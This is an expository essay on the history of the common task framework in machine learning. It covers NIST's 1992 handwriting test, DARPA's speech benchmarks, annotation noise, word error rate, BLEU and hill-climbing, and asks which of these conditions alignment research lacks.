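# The common task framework: how shared benchmarks drove machine learning, and which of their conditions alignment research lacks

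## What a common task is

In the common task framework, many research groups work on the same precisely defined problem and develop their methods on the same data. They submit their results to a referee, who scores them against answers the groups have not seen. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted the framework for speech recognition in the 1980s. It has since become the usual way to judge work in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn rules from examples. Whether it could do as much for AI alignment, roughly the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, depends on whether alignment research meets the conditions the framework needs to work.

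### Twenty-six readers of handwriting

For almost three decades, staff at the US Census Bureau had heard claims that machines would soon read handwriting. In the late 1980s the Bureau asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, to help check these claims, and in 1992 the two held an open test. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes it in detail. Twenty-nine organisations signed up, including AT&T Bell Laboratories, IBM and Kodak. NIST sent each one a disc of more than 300,000 images of single handprinted characters, along with the correct reading of every image. Examples with their answers attached are called training data, and a learning program adjusts itself until its outputs match those answers.

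A second disc followed, with about 85,000 new images, 58,646 of them digits, and no answers. This was the held-out test set, the examples that an organiser keeps out of training and uses only to measure performance. A program can do perfectly on examples it has already seen by memorising them, so only new examples show whether it has learned to read. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Each group ran its system on the images and sent its readings to NIST for scoring. Three groups dropped out, leaving twenty-six.

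The answers that NIST kept back are the ground truth, meaning the answers that a scorer treats as correct. Somebody has to produce them. NIST staff used their own recognition system as an aid and had a person check every reading. For digits this is about as uncontroversial as ground truth gets, and even so a person who read the first 10,000 test digits without seeing the key disagreed with it on 1.57% of them. (The reader went at about two characters a second, so some of that is presumably haste.)

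To compare systems, NIST also needed a metric, a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. The main one was the error rate, the share of characters a system misread. On digits, error rates ranged from 1.56%, for a system from the firm OCR Systems, to 20.72%, for one of five systems from Kaman Sciences. About half the systems were below 5%. The published results, sorted by error rate, form a leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by score.

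That ranking depended on the choice of metric. Many systems could also give a confidence score for each reading, which let a user set the doubtful characters aside for a clerk. In a good system, the error rate on the remaining characters falls quickly as the doubtful ones are removed. The winning entry equalled the human reader when it had to read every character, but it did much worse than its rivals on this second measure, so a census office with plenty of clerks might reasonably have preferred another system.

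One of the systems NIST itself had entered misread 7.7% of the digits. After the conference, NIST staff made several simple changes to that system, mostly refinements of its existing methods, and the error rate fell to 5.0%. Most of the daily work in machine learning is this kind of hill-climbing, in which researchers repeatedly change a system and keep the changes that raise its score.

A benchmark combines a task, a dataset and a metric that a research community adopts as its shared way of comparing methods. This is close to the definition in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adds the public leaderboard as a separate component. Its example is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits derived from NIST's collections. Current methods read about 99.87% of the digits correctly,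 and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

### The ingredients, and who named them

The statistician David Donoho, in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), gives the description of the framework that later writers most often repeat. It has three ingredients:

- a public training dataset, which lists for each observation some measured features and a class label (for a digit, the pixels and the numeral);
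- a set of enrolled competitors, whose common task is to infer from those data a rule for predicting the label;
- a scoring referee, who runs each submitted rule on test data that the competitors cannot reach, and who reports the score objectively and automatically.

The 1992 test differed from Donoho's description of the referee in two ways. NIST competed in the contest it was scoring. It also sent out the test images and collected readings, whereas Donoho's referee takes in the rule itself and runs it privately. Nobody supervised the groups while they had the disc. At the human reader's pace, one person could have labelled all 58,646 digits by hand in a little over eight hours, so the result depended partly on the groups' honesty. There is no sign that anyone cheated, and Wilkinson and colleagues are open about the lack of supervision, but the case shows why later organisers guard their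 test data more closely. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) gives the referee's role to Sage Bionetworks, a research organisation that alone has access to the test set. A related proposal, *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), keeps the hidden test data, the independent referee and the leaderboard, but scores each method on several metrics, because a single number is often not enough to judge whether a method suits a given application.

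Donoho calls the combination of the common task framework and a "predictive modeling culture" the "secret sauce" of machine learning. The statistician Leo Breiman described this culture in 2001. Its members judge a method by how accurately it predicts and are content to leave open what mechanism produced the data, whereas most academic statisticians of the time started from a model of that mechanism. Donoho argues that the combination works because a contest scored on prediction directs all effort to measured performance, so large numbers of people can take part and the judging is quick and unemotional. He adds that a winning rule is nearly ready for use because it has already passed a test, but his footnote contains a counterexample. Netflix paid a million dollars for the best predictor of its customers' film choices and never put the winning algorithm into service.

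Donoho says that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the framework systematically. He does not credit the framework alone, though people tend to leave out that qualification. The pattern he describes is a correlation, and it would also appear if organisers had chosen problems that were ripe for progress.

Sources disagree about who named the framework. Donoho and *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* both credit the computational linguist Mark Liberman, while Raji and colleagues write that Fred Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM, called it the Common Task Framework himself. Both attributions rest on Liberman's obituary of Jelinek, *Fred Jelinek* (2010), in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, but the obituary does not support the attribution to Jelinek. In it, Liberman credits Jelinek with defining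 and promoting the practice of comparing algorithms on shared data by criteria fixed in advance, but not with naming it. Liberman uses the phrase "common task method", in quotation marks, for DARPA's programme. He still used "method" in *Lecture tomorrow at the Simons Foundation* (2015), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log announcing his talk on "Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method".

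The name goes back to Liberman, though his quotation marks may mean he was repeating a phrase already in use at DARPA. Most later readers got the word "framework" from Donoho. Jelinek contributed to the practice, though he had forerunners. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to Bill Highleyman, who set out many of the same principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his dataset to other researchers.

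### Three uses of one test

*Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) distinguishes three uses for a score on a held-out test set: estimating how well a system will do on future data, comparing systems, and improving a system by adjusting it and keeping the best version. The same score may serve all three uses, but it has to meet different requirements for each.

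Estimation demands the most. Write f for the system, x for an input, y for its correct answer, and ℓ for the penalty on a single case (0 if the system is right, 1 if it is wrong). The score on n test cases is the average penalty,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

and the quantity of interest is the expected penalty on a fresh case from the same source,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are enough for a system's test score to stand in for its performance on new cases. The test data must be independent of the system, which means, for instance, that nobody has trained on them. The cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution. And there must be enough of them for chance to average out. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough, and researchers often have to rely on them. The 58,646 digits in the 1992 test, for example,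 came from only 500 writers, who each contributed more than a hundred on average, and digits written by the same person are not independent of one another.

None of this helps if the data come from the wrong source. The handwriting in the 1992 training images came from Census field workers who had chosen to return a form, while the handwriting in the test images came from high-school students who filled in the form during class. The students' digits were harder to read and included many more sevens with a bar through the stem. Wilkinson and colleagues thought the students were probably closer in attitude to the general public filling in a census form, but they still warned buyers not to choose a product based on these scores and advised them to test any system on their own material.

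A test can rank models correctly even if it mismeasures their accuracy, as long as its bias is the same for every model. In Raschka's example, three models have accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%, and the test understates each by ten points. The reported accuracies of 65%, 60% and 55% are all wrong, but the models are still in the right order.

Entrants in the 1992 handwriting recognition test did not all train on the same data. Kodak entered two systems that differed only in that one had seen crossed sevens in training, which reduced the error rate on digits from 4.7% to 4.1%. The German firm AEG trained on the Census workers' images and had an error rate of 3.4%. After the conference it trained on its own collection and got 2.9%, which would have moved it from fifth place to second. The leaderboard therefore ranked each recognition method together with its training data. The order was also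 uncertain, because the entries in third to sixth place were within 0.14 percentage points of each other, while their individual error rates typically varied by 0.12 to 0.23 points from one tenth of the test set to another.

In hill-climbing, developers use a test to guide their next change. The score need only be sensitive enough to distinguish a helpful change from a useless one. But each time a developer consults the test set and acts on the result, the system becomes a little less independent of the data meant for evaluating it. Raschka therefore advises using a test set only once. In practice, researchers reuse test sets constantly, which risks making the scores less meaningful.

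The distinction matters for safety. A laboratory needs only a ranking to choose between two training methods, but it needs the estimate to decide whether to release a system, because the safest of five systems may still be unsafe.

### Questions without an answer key

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody can check. A developer may find that a model follows its instructions in every trial, and still want to know whether it would do the same if it knew it was unobserved. Nobody has the answer to that question the way NIST had the labels. The developer can't find out by watching the model, because it would then no longer be unobserved. The developer could try to convince the model that nobody is watching, but would then have to establish that the model believed it, and nobody has labels for that either.

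Some alignment questions are less awkward. For example, it is often as easy to tell whether a model obeyed a plain instruction as whether a numeral is a 7. Setting out the conditions that the digit test met, or tried to meet, helps show where the common task framework can be expected to work.

1. The ground truth is fixed. A 7 on the test disc remains a 7 whoever enters the contest, and however good the entrants become.
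2. Scoring is cheap. Once the key existed, NIST could score 118 submissions by comparing lists of characters.
3. The competitors agree on the target. Everyone accepted that a system which misread fewer characters was, other things equal, a better one.
4. The test cases represent the cases that matter. For the Census Bureau these were the forms that the public would actually send in.
5. The subject does not react to the test. A digit recogniser gives the same reading of the same image whether the image comes from a test disc or from a real form.
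6. Failures can be survived and learned from. NIST's system misread thousands of digits at no cost to anyone, and its makers improved it afterwards.

Accounts of the common task framework usually list fixed answers, easy scoring and an agreed target as its conditions. Donoho's ingredients presuppose all three, in the class labels, the automatic referee and the common task. The accounts often leave the other conditions unstated. Of these, they mention representative test cases most often, since statisticians build them into their sampling assumptions, and most of the participants in 1992 pointed out that the two discs did not match. There was much less reason to write down that the subject must not react to being tested, or that its failures must be survivable, when the subject was a program for reading digits. Such a program cannot tell whether it is reading digits for a test or for a real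 census, and its mistakes did no harm until somebody bought it.

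## How DARPA's speech programme made shared evaluation the rule

By about 1960 most parts of the common task framework were in use somewhere, but no sponsor required a whole field to use them together. DARPA began requiring this for speech recognition in the mid-1980s. By then a prominent engineer had accused the field of relying on glamour and deceit, and an earlier DARPA speech programme had ended without a successor even though it met its targets.

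### Highleyman's digits

Bill Highleyman, one of the framework's forerunners, worked at Bell Laboratories in the late 1950s on a machine for reading hand-printed numerals. The machine separated each pair of digits, such as 3 and 8, with a hyperplane. This meant checking whether a weighted sum of measurements of the image was above or below a threshold. Ten digits make 45 pairs, so the machine needed 45 hyperplanes. Highleyman adjusted the weights step by step to reduce misread digits, then tested the machine on the half of his samples he had set aside. It read 73% of them correctly. Highleyman (2017) recalls that Bell Labs then ended the project, having decided that linear methods did not suit hand-printed numbers.

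The test did not justify so broad a conclusion, because a held-out test measures how well a system performs but not why. In *Datasets*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) reproduce a 1999 leaderboard for the MNIST digits on which a pairwise linear classifier, the same general kind as Highleyman's, misread only 7.6%. It had 60,000 training images, already centred and scaled to a common size, so Highleyman may have lacked good data more than a good method.

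Highleyman announced his data in 1963, and other researchers used it. The *‘Highleyman’s AI’ directory*, an online collection of the papers, includes a 1968 study by Munson and colleagues with new experiments on the same characters. But nobody organised these comparisons, set a deadline for them or scored the entries.

### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce, a senior research manager at Bell Labs, chaired the committee that reviewed machine translation for the US government. Its 1966 report, known as the ALPAC report, recommended that the government spend its money "hardheadedly" on realistic, fairly short-range goals. Pierce's own 1969 letter about speech recognition, "Whither Speech Recognition?", was much ruder. He compared the people who built recognisers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". He wrote that the typical one builds an elaborate system that does very little or fails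 for obscure reasons, and that nobody gains any clear knowledge from the work, which he called "an experience, not an experiment".

A common test can address part of this. Comparing two systems' error counts on the same recordings is at least an experiment, even if nobody can explain why one makes half as many errors as the other.

In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to the DARPA manager Charles Wayne, Church (2017) blames Pierce's two documents for the "funding winter" that followed. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a large government speech programme began after Pierce's letter appeared.

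### The programme of the 1970s

In 1971 a group of scientists proposed a five-year effort to build a machine that could understand connected speech, and ARPA (DARPA's earlier name) funded it. The group set numerical goals for the system, which was to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and many speakers, within a constrained task, and misunderstand fewer than 10% of requests.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Liberman treats the programme as a failure that lost its funding early, and dates the gap in American funding for speech recognition from 1975 to 1986. Raj Reddy, who led the speech group at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), describes a success in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. His group's Harpy system first met the specification in September 1976. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood 5% of requests and needed about a tenth of the computing that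 the planners had allowed for. Reddy calls this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true "on time and within budget".

Reddy was describing his own laboratory's work, but the programme's steering committee broadly agrees with him. Its summary, *Speech understanding systems* (1977), also describes a five-year effort. It reports that Harpy interpreted 91% of sentences correctly for five speakers, so even by that figure the error rate was under 10%. The programme therefore seems to have run its full five years and met its main targets, although five is a small number to count as "many speakers".

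Part of the reason nobody extended the programme may be that meeting its targets proved less than it appeared to. As Reddy lists them, the targets specified the vocabulary size and the permitted error, but not the task or a common set of recordings. CMU used a document-retrieval task. Its second system, Hearsay-II, misunderstood 16% of requests with Harpy's simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one, and the roughly 100 sentences in that test came from its own training data. A sponsor could believe all these figures and still have little idea how the systems would handle sentences chosen by someone else.

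Liberman also seems to put the end of the gap slightly too late. *Speech Recognition* (Baumann, 1986), the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, covers research from September 1985 onwards, so the break lasted closer to nine years than eleven.

### What the new programme required

Barocas and colleagues describe a funding climate in which agencies hesitated to sponsor AI because it had so often promised more than it could deliver. They credit Charles Wayne, as DARPA's programme manager, with the way round this, which was to make rigorous evaluation part of the programme itself. Liberman tells much the same story. In his account the arrangement had these parts:

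- a detailed definition of the task, which the managers negotiated with the researchers and then published;
- scoring software, also published, so that any group could compute its own score in the same way as the referee;
- shared data for training systems and for testing them during development;
- separate evaluation data, which the organisers withheld until the formal test;
- a neutral scorer, the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which became NIST in 1988;
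- a duty on participants to disclose their methods to one another.

The idea had precedents. George Doddington of Texas Instruments had earlier compared commercial speech recognisers by playing the same recorded words to each. In 1985, David Pallett of the NBS published a paper on assessing recognisers. He accepted that no test could fully characterise a recogniser, but argued that well-documented tests on widely available recordings were still worth running. He later based DARPA's procedures on the model in that paper.

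It is less clear that Wayne started this. Baumann, who organised the 1986 workshop, names Commander Allen Sears as the manager of the speech programme. In February 1986 Sears announced that Pallett would manage performance evaluation and data collection. Sears still held the post in March 1987, according to DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a later workshop. Wayne may have shaped the plan from another position, or later writers may have credited him with some of his predecessor's work. Church, who knew Wayne, thinks his larger contribution was subtler than running competitions.

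Sears also wanted common tests to encourage cooperation, which he told the 1986 workshop was the essence of the programme. He said groups should adopt whatever worked, regardless of who had invented it. Fred Jelinek, a guest reviewer from IBM, warned that the "not-invented-here syndrome" is hard to break. A rival's technique is harder to dismiss when it has just done better than yours on the same sentences, and you can copy it if its inventors have to explain it.

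The programme appealed to sceptical managers because they no longer had to rely on researchers' own accounts of their progress. Church calls the idea "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and doubts that any other sort of speech programme could have won funding in America at the time. A manager could show superiors a chart of error rates falling from one meeting to the next, or stop funding the work if they did not fall.

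Koch and Peterson (2024) generalise this point in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. In most sciences, colleagues judge a result over years by reviewing it, citing it, and building on it or ignoring it, and they weigh many qualities at once. Funders find that process slow and hard to interpret. A benchmark replaces it with a single measure, predictive accuracy, and gives an answer immediately. In exchange, Koch and Peterson argue, researchers give up much of their freedom to set their own agenda. Liberman reports that some speech researchers complained of this, saying it was like being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

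### The test of March 1987

The first of the new benchmark tests was much less tidy than the list above suggests. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987) and companion paper on the test material describe how it was meant to work, with later notes on what actually happened.

The task was to transcribe spoken requests to a naval database. BBN, a Massachusetts research firm and one of the two competitors, devised about 950 sentence patterns and generated about 2,800 sentences from them, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Texas Instruments recorded people reading these sentences aloud, and the recordings became the Resource Management corpus. Because the speakers read from a script, the organisers could use it as the answer key with little extra work.

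The original plan was to test each system on 1,200 recorded sentences. In January 1987 representatives of DARPA, the NBS and the research groups cut this to 100, partly because the systems took so long to process each sentence. The two competing systems, from BBN and CMU, were given different tests because BBN's had to be trained on each person's voice, while CMU's was meant to work for anyone. BBN's was tested on 25 sentences from each of four speakers whose training recordings were complete, and CMU's on ten sentences from each of ten new speakers.

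The NBS sent out the recordings in the last week of February, about a month before the workshop. Each group had to process every sentence twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which, and once without it, so that the system had to choose among roughly 1,000 words at every point. Three visitors also went to both sites and read 30 sentences each into a headset microphone. The protocol allowed half an hour for the systems to recognise these one by one while the speaker waited. The systems managed three to five sentences, and the visitors read the rest aloud to be processed later.

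Pallett's rules for reporting were strict in some places and lax in others. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Groups could not leave out sentences that their system had failed to parse. But they only had to report the percentage of words the system recognised correctly. They did not have to report how many extra words it had inserted, so a system that produced too many words could look more accurate than it was. Groups also had to describe their grammars, and Pallett asked them to document their system designs and hardware.

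Each group scored itself with its own software, which caused trouble even though Pallett had specified how to write the words down. BBN's system gave "San Diego" as two words where the official vocabulary had one, and CMU's produced entries such as "CITRUS-1", apparently to mark one of several pronunciations. The groups' formulas could also differ. In a paper in the DARPA proceedings, BBN's researchers divided the total errors by the number of words spoken plus the number wrongly inserted. A system that got ten words in a hundred wrong and inserted ten more would have an error rate of 18% by that formula, but 20% if the errors were divided by the words spoken alone.

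The test data were not properly hidden either. Neither system had trained on the test recordings, but both groups had the full list of sentences, including the test sentences, and Pallett acknowledges that in some cases they had adapted their grammars to it. His rules forbade tuning a system by repeated runs on the test material, but allowed repeated runs to compare different grammars, training strategies and algorithms. Pallett himself wrote that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material".

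BBN presented its results at the workshop, and CMU followed about a month later. The NBS analysed both sets and circulated the analysis within the DARPA research community. The organisers call the exercise a dress rehearsal in their foreword to the proceedings.

DARPA decided that there would be a test, but the contractors who would take it did a good deal of the design. BBN wrote the sentences and insisted that test speakers have a full set of training recordings. CMU asked for sentences short enough to read in six seconds. SRI checked whether any of the proposed speakers had unusual voices. This does not much resemble an outside authority imposing its terms on a field, which Koch and Peterson's argument might lead one to expect.

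### Repairs

Pallett and the contractors fixed many of these faults over the next two years. In *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures for the June 1988 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, Pallett (1988) acknowledges that progress was slow. For the October 1987 test, the NBS combined the best features of several groups' scoring programs into one standard program. But it also reused 40 sentences on which BBN's system had made mistakes in March, hoping to show progress on them. Reusing them lowered the overall scores, and nobody carried out the analysis that was supposed to justify the choice. The NBS had also tended to pick consecutive sentences from a recording session, although speakers read more carefully at the start of a session than at the end.

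Pallett reports that the best results in October 1987 were around 96% of words correct, and that without a grammar the figure could be as low as 20%. The gap overstates what a grammar contributed, because it compares a best case with something like a worst case. But the grammar plainly improved the scores a lot, and it was the part of the system that groups had been able to fit to known sentences.

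In June 1988 both kinds of system were finally tested on the same 300 sentences, with one compulsory grammar. Eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in recordings that groups might have used for training, so researchers agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. The NBS still held back the recordings it had reserved for formal evaluation, and released the first of them only for the 1989 tests.

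The standard scoring program missed many of the mistakes made by very poor systems, because it matched a system's output to the script in the way that required the fewest corrections. A researcher named Hunt simulated a recogniser that dropped 26.9% of the words, and the program's method reported only 0.16% as dropped. Its figure for the share of words correct was close, at 19.4% against a true 19.0%. The bias was small for good systems.

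By 1992 Doddington was calling the division of data into training, development test and evaluation test "now-standard". His *CSR Corpus Development* describes the next corpus, in which people read aloud from the *Wall Street Journal*. The older corpus had become too easy, and its language was artificial. This time a committee of twelve, with members from IBM and AT&T as well as the regular contractors, negotiated the rules, meeting ten times in a few months. Some members wanted groups to train on any data they liked, so that better data could count as progress. Others wanted everyone to train on the same data, so that any gain would reflect a better method. The committee could not agree and recommended several alternatives. The 1992 handwriting test had left the same question open when AEG improved its score by switching to its own training images.

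The committee also had to weigh realism against the effort of producing reference transcripts. Spontaneous speech was closer to real use, but someone had to transcribe it by hand, whereas read speech came with its script. The committee chose read speech for most of the training data and spontaneous speech for most of the much smaller test set.

### Beyond speech

NIST extended the approach to text retrieval, the task of finding documents in a large collection that are relevant to a request, with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), first held in 1992. No script supplied the answers here, and nobody could read hundreds of thousands of documents for every request, so NIST pooled the documents that the competing systems ranked highest, had people judge those, and treated the rest as irrelevant. The entrants thus helped to produce the ground truth, and a system got no credit for a relevant document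 it ranked too low to enter the pool unless another system had ranked it highly.

Liberman reports that DARPA funded four sites to work on the task and that about 40 laboratories took part, so most took the tests without being paid to. They got data they could not have afforded to collect, a credible score and a look at the other laboratories' methods.

DARPA's own explanation of its success in language technology includes factors besides the "Common Task Method". In a 2020 account summarised by the AAAI, the main American association for AI research, Liberman and Wayne also list strong multiyear funding, larger datasets and faster computers. How much of the later progress each factor caused is a separate question.

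Liberman measured the change in researchers' habits by counting the papers that relied on published data and published metrics. None of the 34 papers at a 1983 conference did, but nearly all of 274 papers did in 2010. Most of their authors had never received money from the programme that started the practice.

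## Fixed answers, automatic scoring and the hill-climbing loop

A telephone conversation has no script to serve as the answer key, unlike the sentences in DARPA's 1987 tests. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out that conversational speech has no objective ground truth beyond what human transcribers write down. Transcribers do not fully agree with one another.

### Making the key

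Researchers call this work annotation, and even scripted speech needs a little of it. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, explains that listeners typically only had to decide whether a speaker had said the prompted words. They worked from the cleanest recording available, and a committee often handled the hardest material. Lippmann puts the error in the finished transcripts below 0.009% for spoken digits and below 0.4% for sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*, but only below 4% for spontaneous telephone conversation.

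Researchers came to cite 4% as the human error rate on Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss a set topic. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) found that this figure rested on a "personal communication" with no data behind it. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes speech and text collections to researchers, had better evidence. It compared different people's transcripts of similar calls and found that transcribers disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words when they worked very carefully, and on 9.6% when they worked quickly. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) adds that hesitations and false starts caused most of the disagreement in the quick transcripts.

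Liberman puts human disagreement on Switchboard at about 5 to 6%, and Microsoft and IBM got similar results on the same test calls by different methods. To measure ordinary professional performance, Microsoft sent the recordings through its normal commercial transcription service, where one person transcribes and a second corrects. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports an error rate of 5.9%. IBM was much more thorough, with three people transcribing the calls independently and a fourth checking their work, for a total of 12 to 18 passes through the audio. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) reports an error rate of 5.1%, but this is only the best transcriber's result, and IBM chose that transcriber by looking at the scores on the test itself.

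On CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, the two estimates were much further apart, at 11.3% and 6.8%. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could hear the whole conversation, while Microsoft's got each utterance separately. People who know each other leave a lot unsaid, so the context would have helped.

These disagreements set a noise floor, a level of error below which a score mostly reflects how the annotators wrote things down. Microsoft's recogniser scored 5.8% on Switchboard, against 5.9% for its human transcribers. The test has about 21,000 words, so the recogniser's lead was about 21 words, which Stolcke and Droppo found was not statistically significant. Some of the errors on both sides were only spelling differences. The scoring program marked the recogniser wrong five times for writing "jeeze" instead of "jeez",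 and on CallHome it marked the humans wrong seven times for writing "bensi" instead of "bentsy". A system can eliminate such errors only by learning the spelling habits of whoever made the answer key.

The floor depends on how the transcribers work. Stolcke and Droppo note that one could hire more transcribers or let them confer, and they ask where to draw the line. One could also give the transcribers rules for settling ambiguous cases. They would then agree more often, but partly because they were following the same rules rather than because they understood the speaker better.

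Human transcripts are also useful as a control. By an apparent oversight, 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appeared in the training data. Microsoft's recogniser had an error rate of 5.9% on those speakers and 7.5% on the other four. Human transcribers, who had not trained on any of the speakers, had similar error rates of 6.0% and 7.7%, so the recogniser did worse on the four new speakers because they were harder to understand, not because they were missing from its training data.

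### One label or three

Many benchmarks deal with unreliable annotators by collecting several labels for each item and taking the majority answer. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the aim is to find the better of two systems on yes-or-no questions, the money is usually better spent on labelling more items once each. An organiser who can afford 3,000 labels should label 3,000 items once rather than 1,000 items three times.

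To see why, suppose each label is right with probability q, which is more than one half, and that label errors are unrelated to the systems' errors. Let ε be the better system's true lead in accuracy. Score each item +1 if only the better system matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two systems agree. The average of these scores is the lead that the benchmark will show, and its expected value is

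(2q − 1)ε.

If annotators are right 80% of the time, a true lead of five points shrinks to three. A majority of three annotators is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, here 89.6%, which brings the lead back up to about four points. In general, taking three labels in place of one multiplies the expected lead by

[2(3q² − 2q³) − 1] / (2q − 1) = 1 + 2q(1 − q),

and this can never exceed 1.5. Using the same money to triple the number of items leaves the expected lead at three points but shrinks the random fluctuation around it by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. More items therefore help more than better labels.

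This calculation compares bounds on the chance of picking the wrong system, so it is suggestive but not a proof. Dorner and Hardt use the theory of rare events to prove the result for large enough budgets. For smaller budgets, they searched more than four billion combinations of settings by computer and found no exceptions.

Single labels are much worse for estimating a system's accuracy. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, a system with a true accuracy of 90% would score 74%, and one at 95% would score 77%. As in Raschka's example, the systems are still ranked correctly but their scores are wrong, so Dorner and Hardt make an exception for cases where the error rate itself matters. They make another where collecting the unlabelled items is expensive.

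Dorner and Hardt's result also depends on the labelling mistakes not favouring the worse system, as they might if it had trained on part of the test set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* examines naturally occurring mistakes in ten widely used test sets and warns that they could mislead people about which model performs best. This is compatible with the theorem, because real annotators can repeat the same mistake, and a system may learn to make it too. Dorner and Hardt advise organisers to collect several labels per item on a small sample, to find out whether people understand the question, before labelling the rest once.

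### Word error rate

Once there is a key, scoring needs a rule that a program can apply. The standard one for speech is word error rate. The program lines up a system's output with the reference transcript using as few corrections as possible, then counts the words the system got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

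Suppose the reference is "show me the ships in port" and the system produces "show me ships in the port". It left out "the" before "ships" and added one before "port", so its word error rate is (0 + 1 + 1)/6, or 33%, even though all six words are right and only their order is wrong. Ignoring insertions, as DARPA's reporting rules allowed in March 1987, would give the system credit for five words out of six. When insertions count, the error rate can exceed 100% if a system adds enough extra words.

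A program can calculate the word error rate for any number of systems and will always give the same answer. The disadvantage is that every word counts equally. In Stolcke and Droppo's comparison, the recogniser's most common substitution was to mistake a hesitation such as "uh" for an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh". Human transcribers rarely did this. The two signals are opposites, since people say "uh" to show that they want to speak and "uh-huh" to show that the other person should carry on. But confusing them adds no more to the error rate than writing "a" for "the". Microsoft's team also improved its system's score, without making it any better at recognising speech, by having it delete every "uh" and "um" from its output, since under NIST's scoring rules these could only add errors.

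### BLEU and the many right answers

Word error rate works because speech has more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence can be translated in many ways. Koehn (2011) shows ten translations of one Chinese sentence, a typical example from a 2001 NIST evaluation set, and remarks that translators who saw the same sentence again the next day would produce yet more versions. People can judge whether a translation is good, but they are too slow and expensive for a laboratory to use after every small change to its system.

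In 2001 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic substitute called BLEU. It compares the system's translation with one or more human translations by counting the short sequences of words they share, which *N-Gram Matching Metrics* gives as typically up to four words long. In the usual version,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where p₁ is the share of the system's single words that also occur in a human translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. A word or sequence earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the human version, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Without it, a system could score well by printing only the few words it was sure of.

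If a human translated a request as "show me the ships in port", most people would also accept "show me ships in the port" from a translation system. All six of the system's words match, as do two of its five word pairs, but none of its three-word sequences do. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences together, so the sentence scores zero. This problem is smaller over a long document, where some longer sequences will match, and with several human translations, which give the system more chances to match. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) write that BLEU was designed for both of these conditions, but that researchers often score single sentences against a single human translation. They add that developers train translation systems directly to maximise BLEU.

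Coughlin (2003), in *Correlating Automated and Human Assessments of Machine Translation Quality*, compared BLEU with 124 human evaluations and found that it followed human judgement closely, provided that the systems were translating the same material or there was enough of it. To Coughlin's surprise, this held with only one human translation for comparison. Three years later Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that the field relied on BLEU too much. They showed that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation, and gave two important cases in which BLEU did not match human judgement.

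Both findings can be true. A metric can match human judgments across a hundred comparisons and still misjudge a particular kind of improvement, such as better wording that differs from the human translator's. Callison-Burch and colleagues also pointed out that researchers had dismissed some lines of work because they did not raise BLEU scores. Those researchers could not have learned of their mistake from BLEU, since they had relied on it when they decided to stop.

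### The loop

A researcher with an answer key and an automatic metric can hill-climb alone by changing the system, scoring it, keeping or discarding the change, and repeating. How quickly the system improves depends heavily on how much time and money each scoring run takes.

At the pace of the live test in March 1987, 100 sentences would have taken roughly ten to seventeen hours. Formal tests were later held about twice a year. Richard Schwartz of BBN was among the researchers who complained about being tested. But the scoring software was free and computers kept getting faster, and the researchers who had objected began to test themselves between the official evaluations, eventually about every hour. With hourly tests, they could check whether that morning's idea had worked, as well as showing sponsors how the laboratory was doing in the official ones.

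Frequent scoring makes very small gains worth having. Suppose a recogniser gets 20% of words wrong, and each successful change removes one error in every 200. The first success brings the error rate down only to 19.9%. After n successes it is

20% × 0.995ⁿ,

which falls below 10% after 139 of them. If one attempt in ten succeeds, halving the error rate takes about 1,400 attempts. At one attempt for each twice-yearly test, that is about 700 years. At one an hour, eight hours a day, it is about eight months. A real laboratory would of course put many changes into each twice-yearly entry, but it would then have trouble working out which of them had helped.

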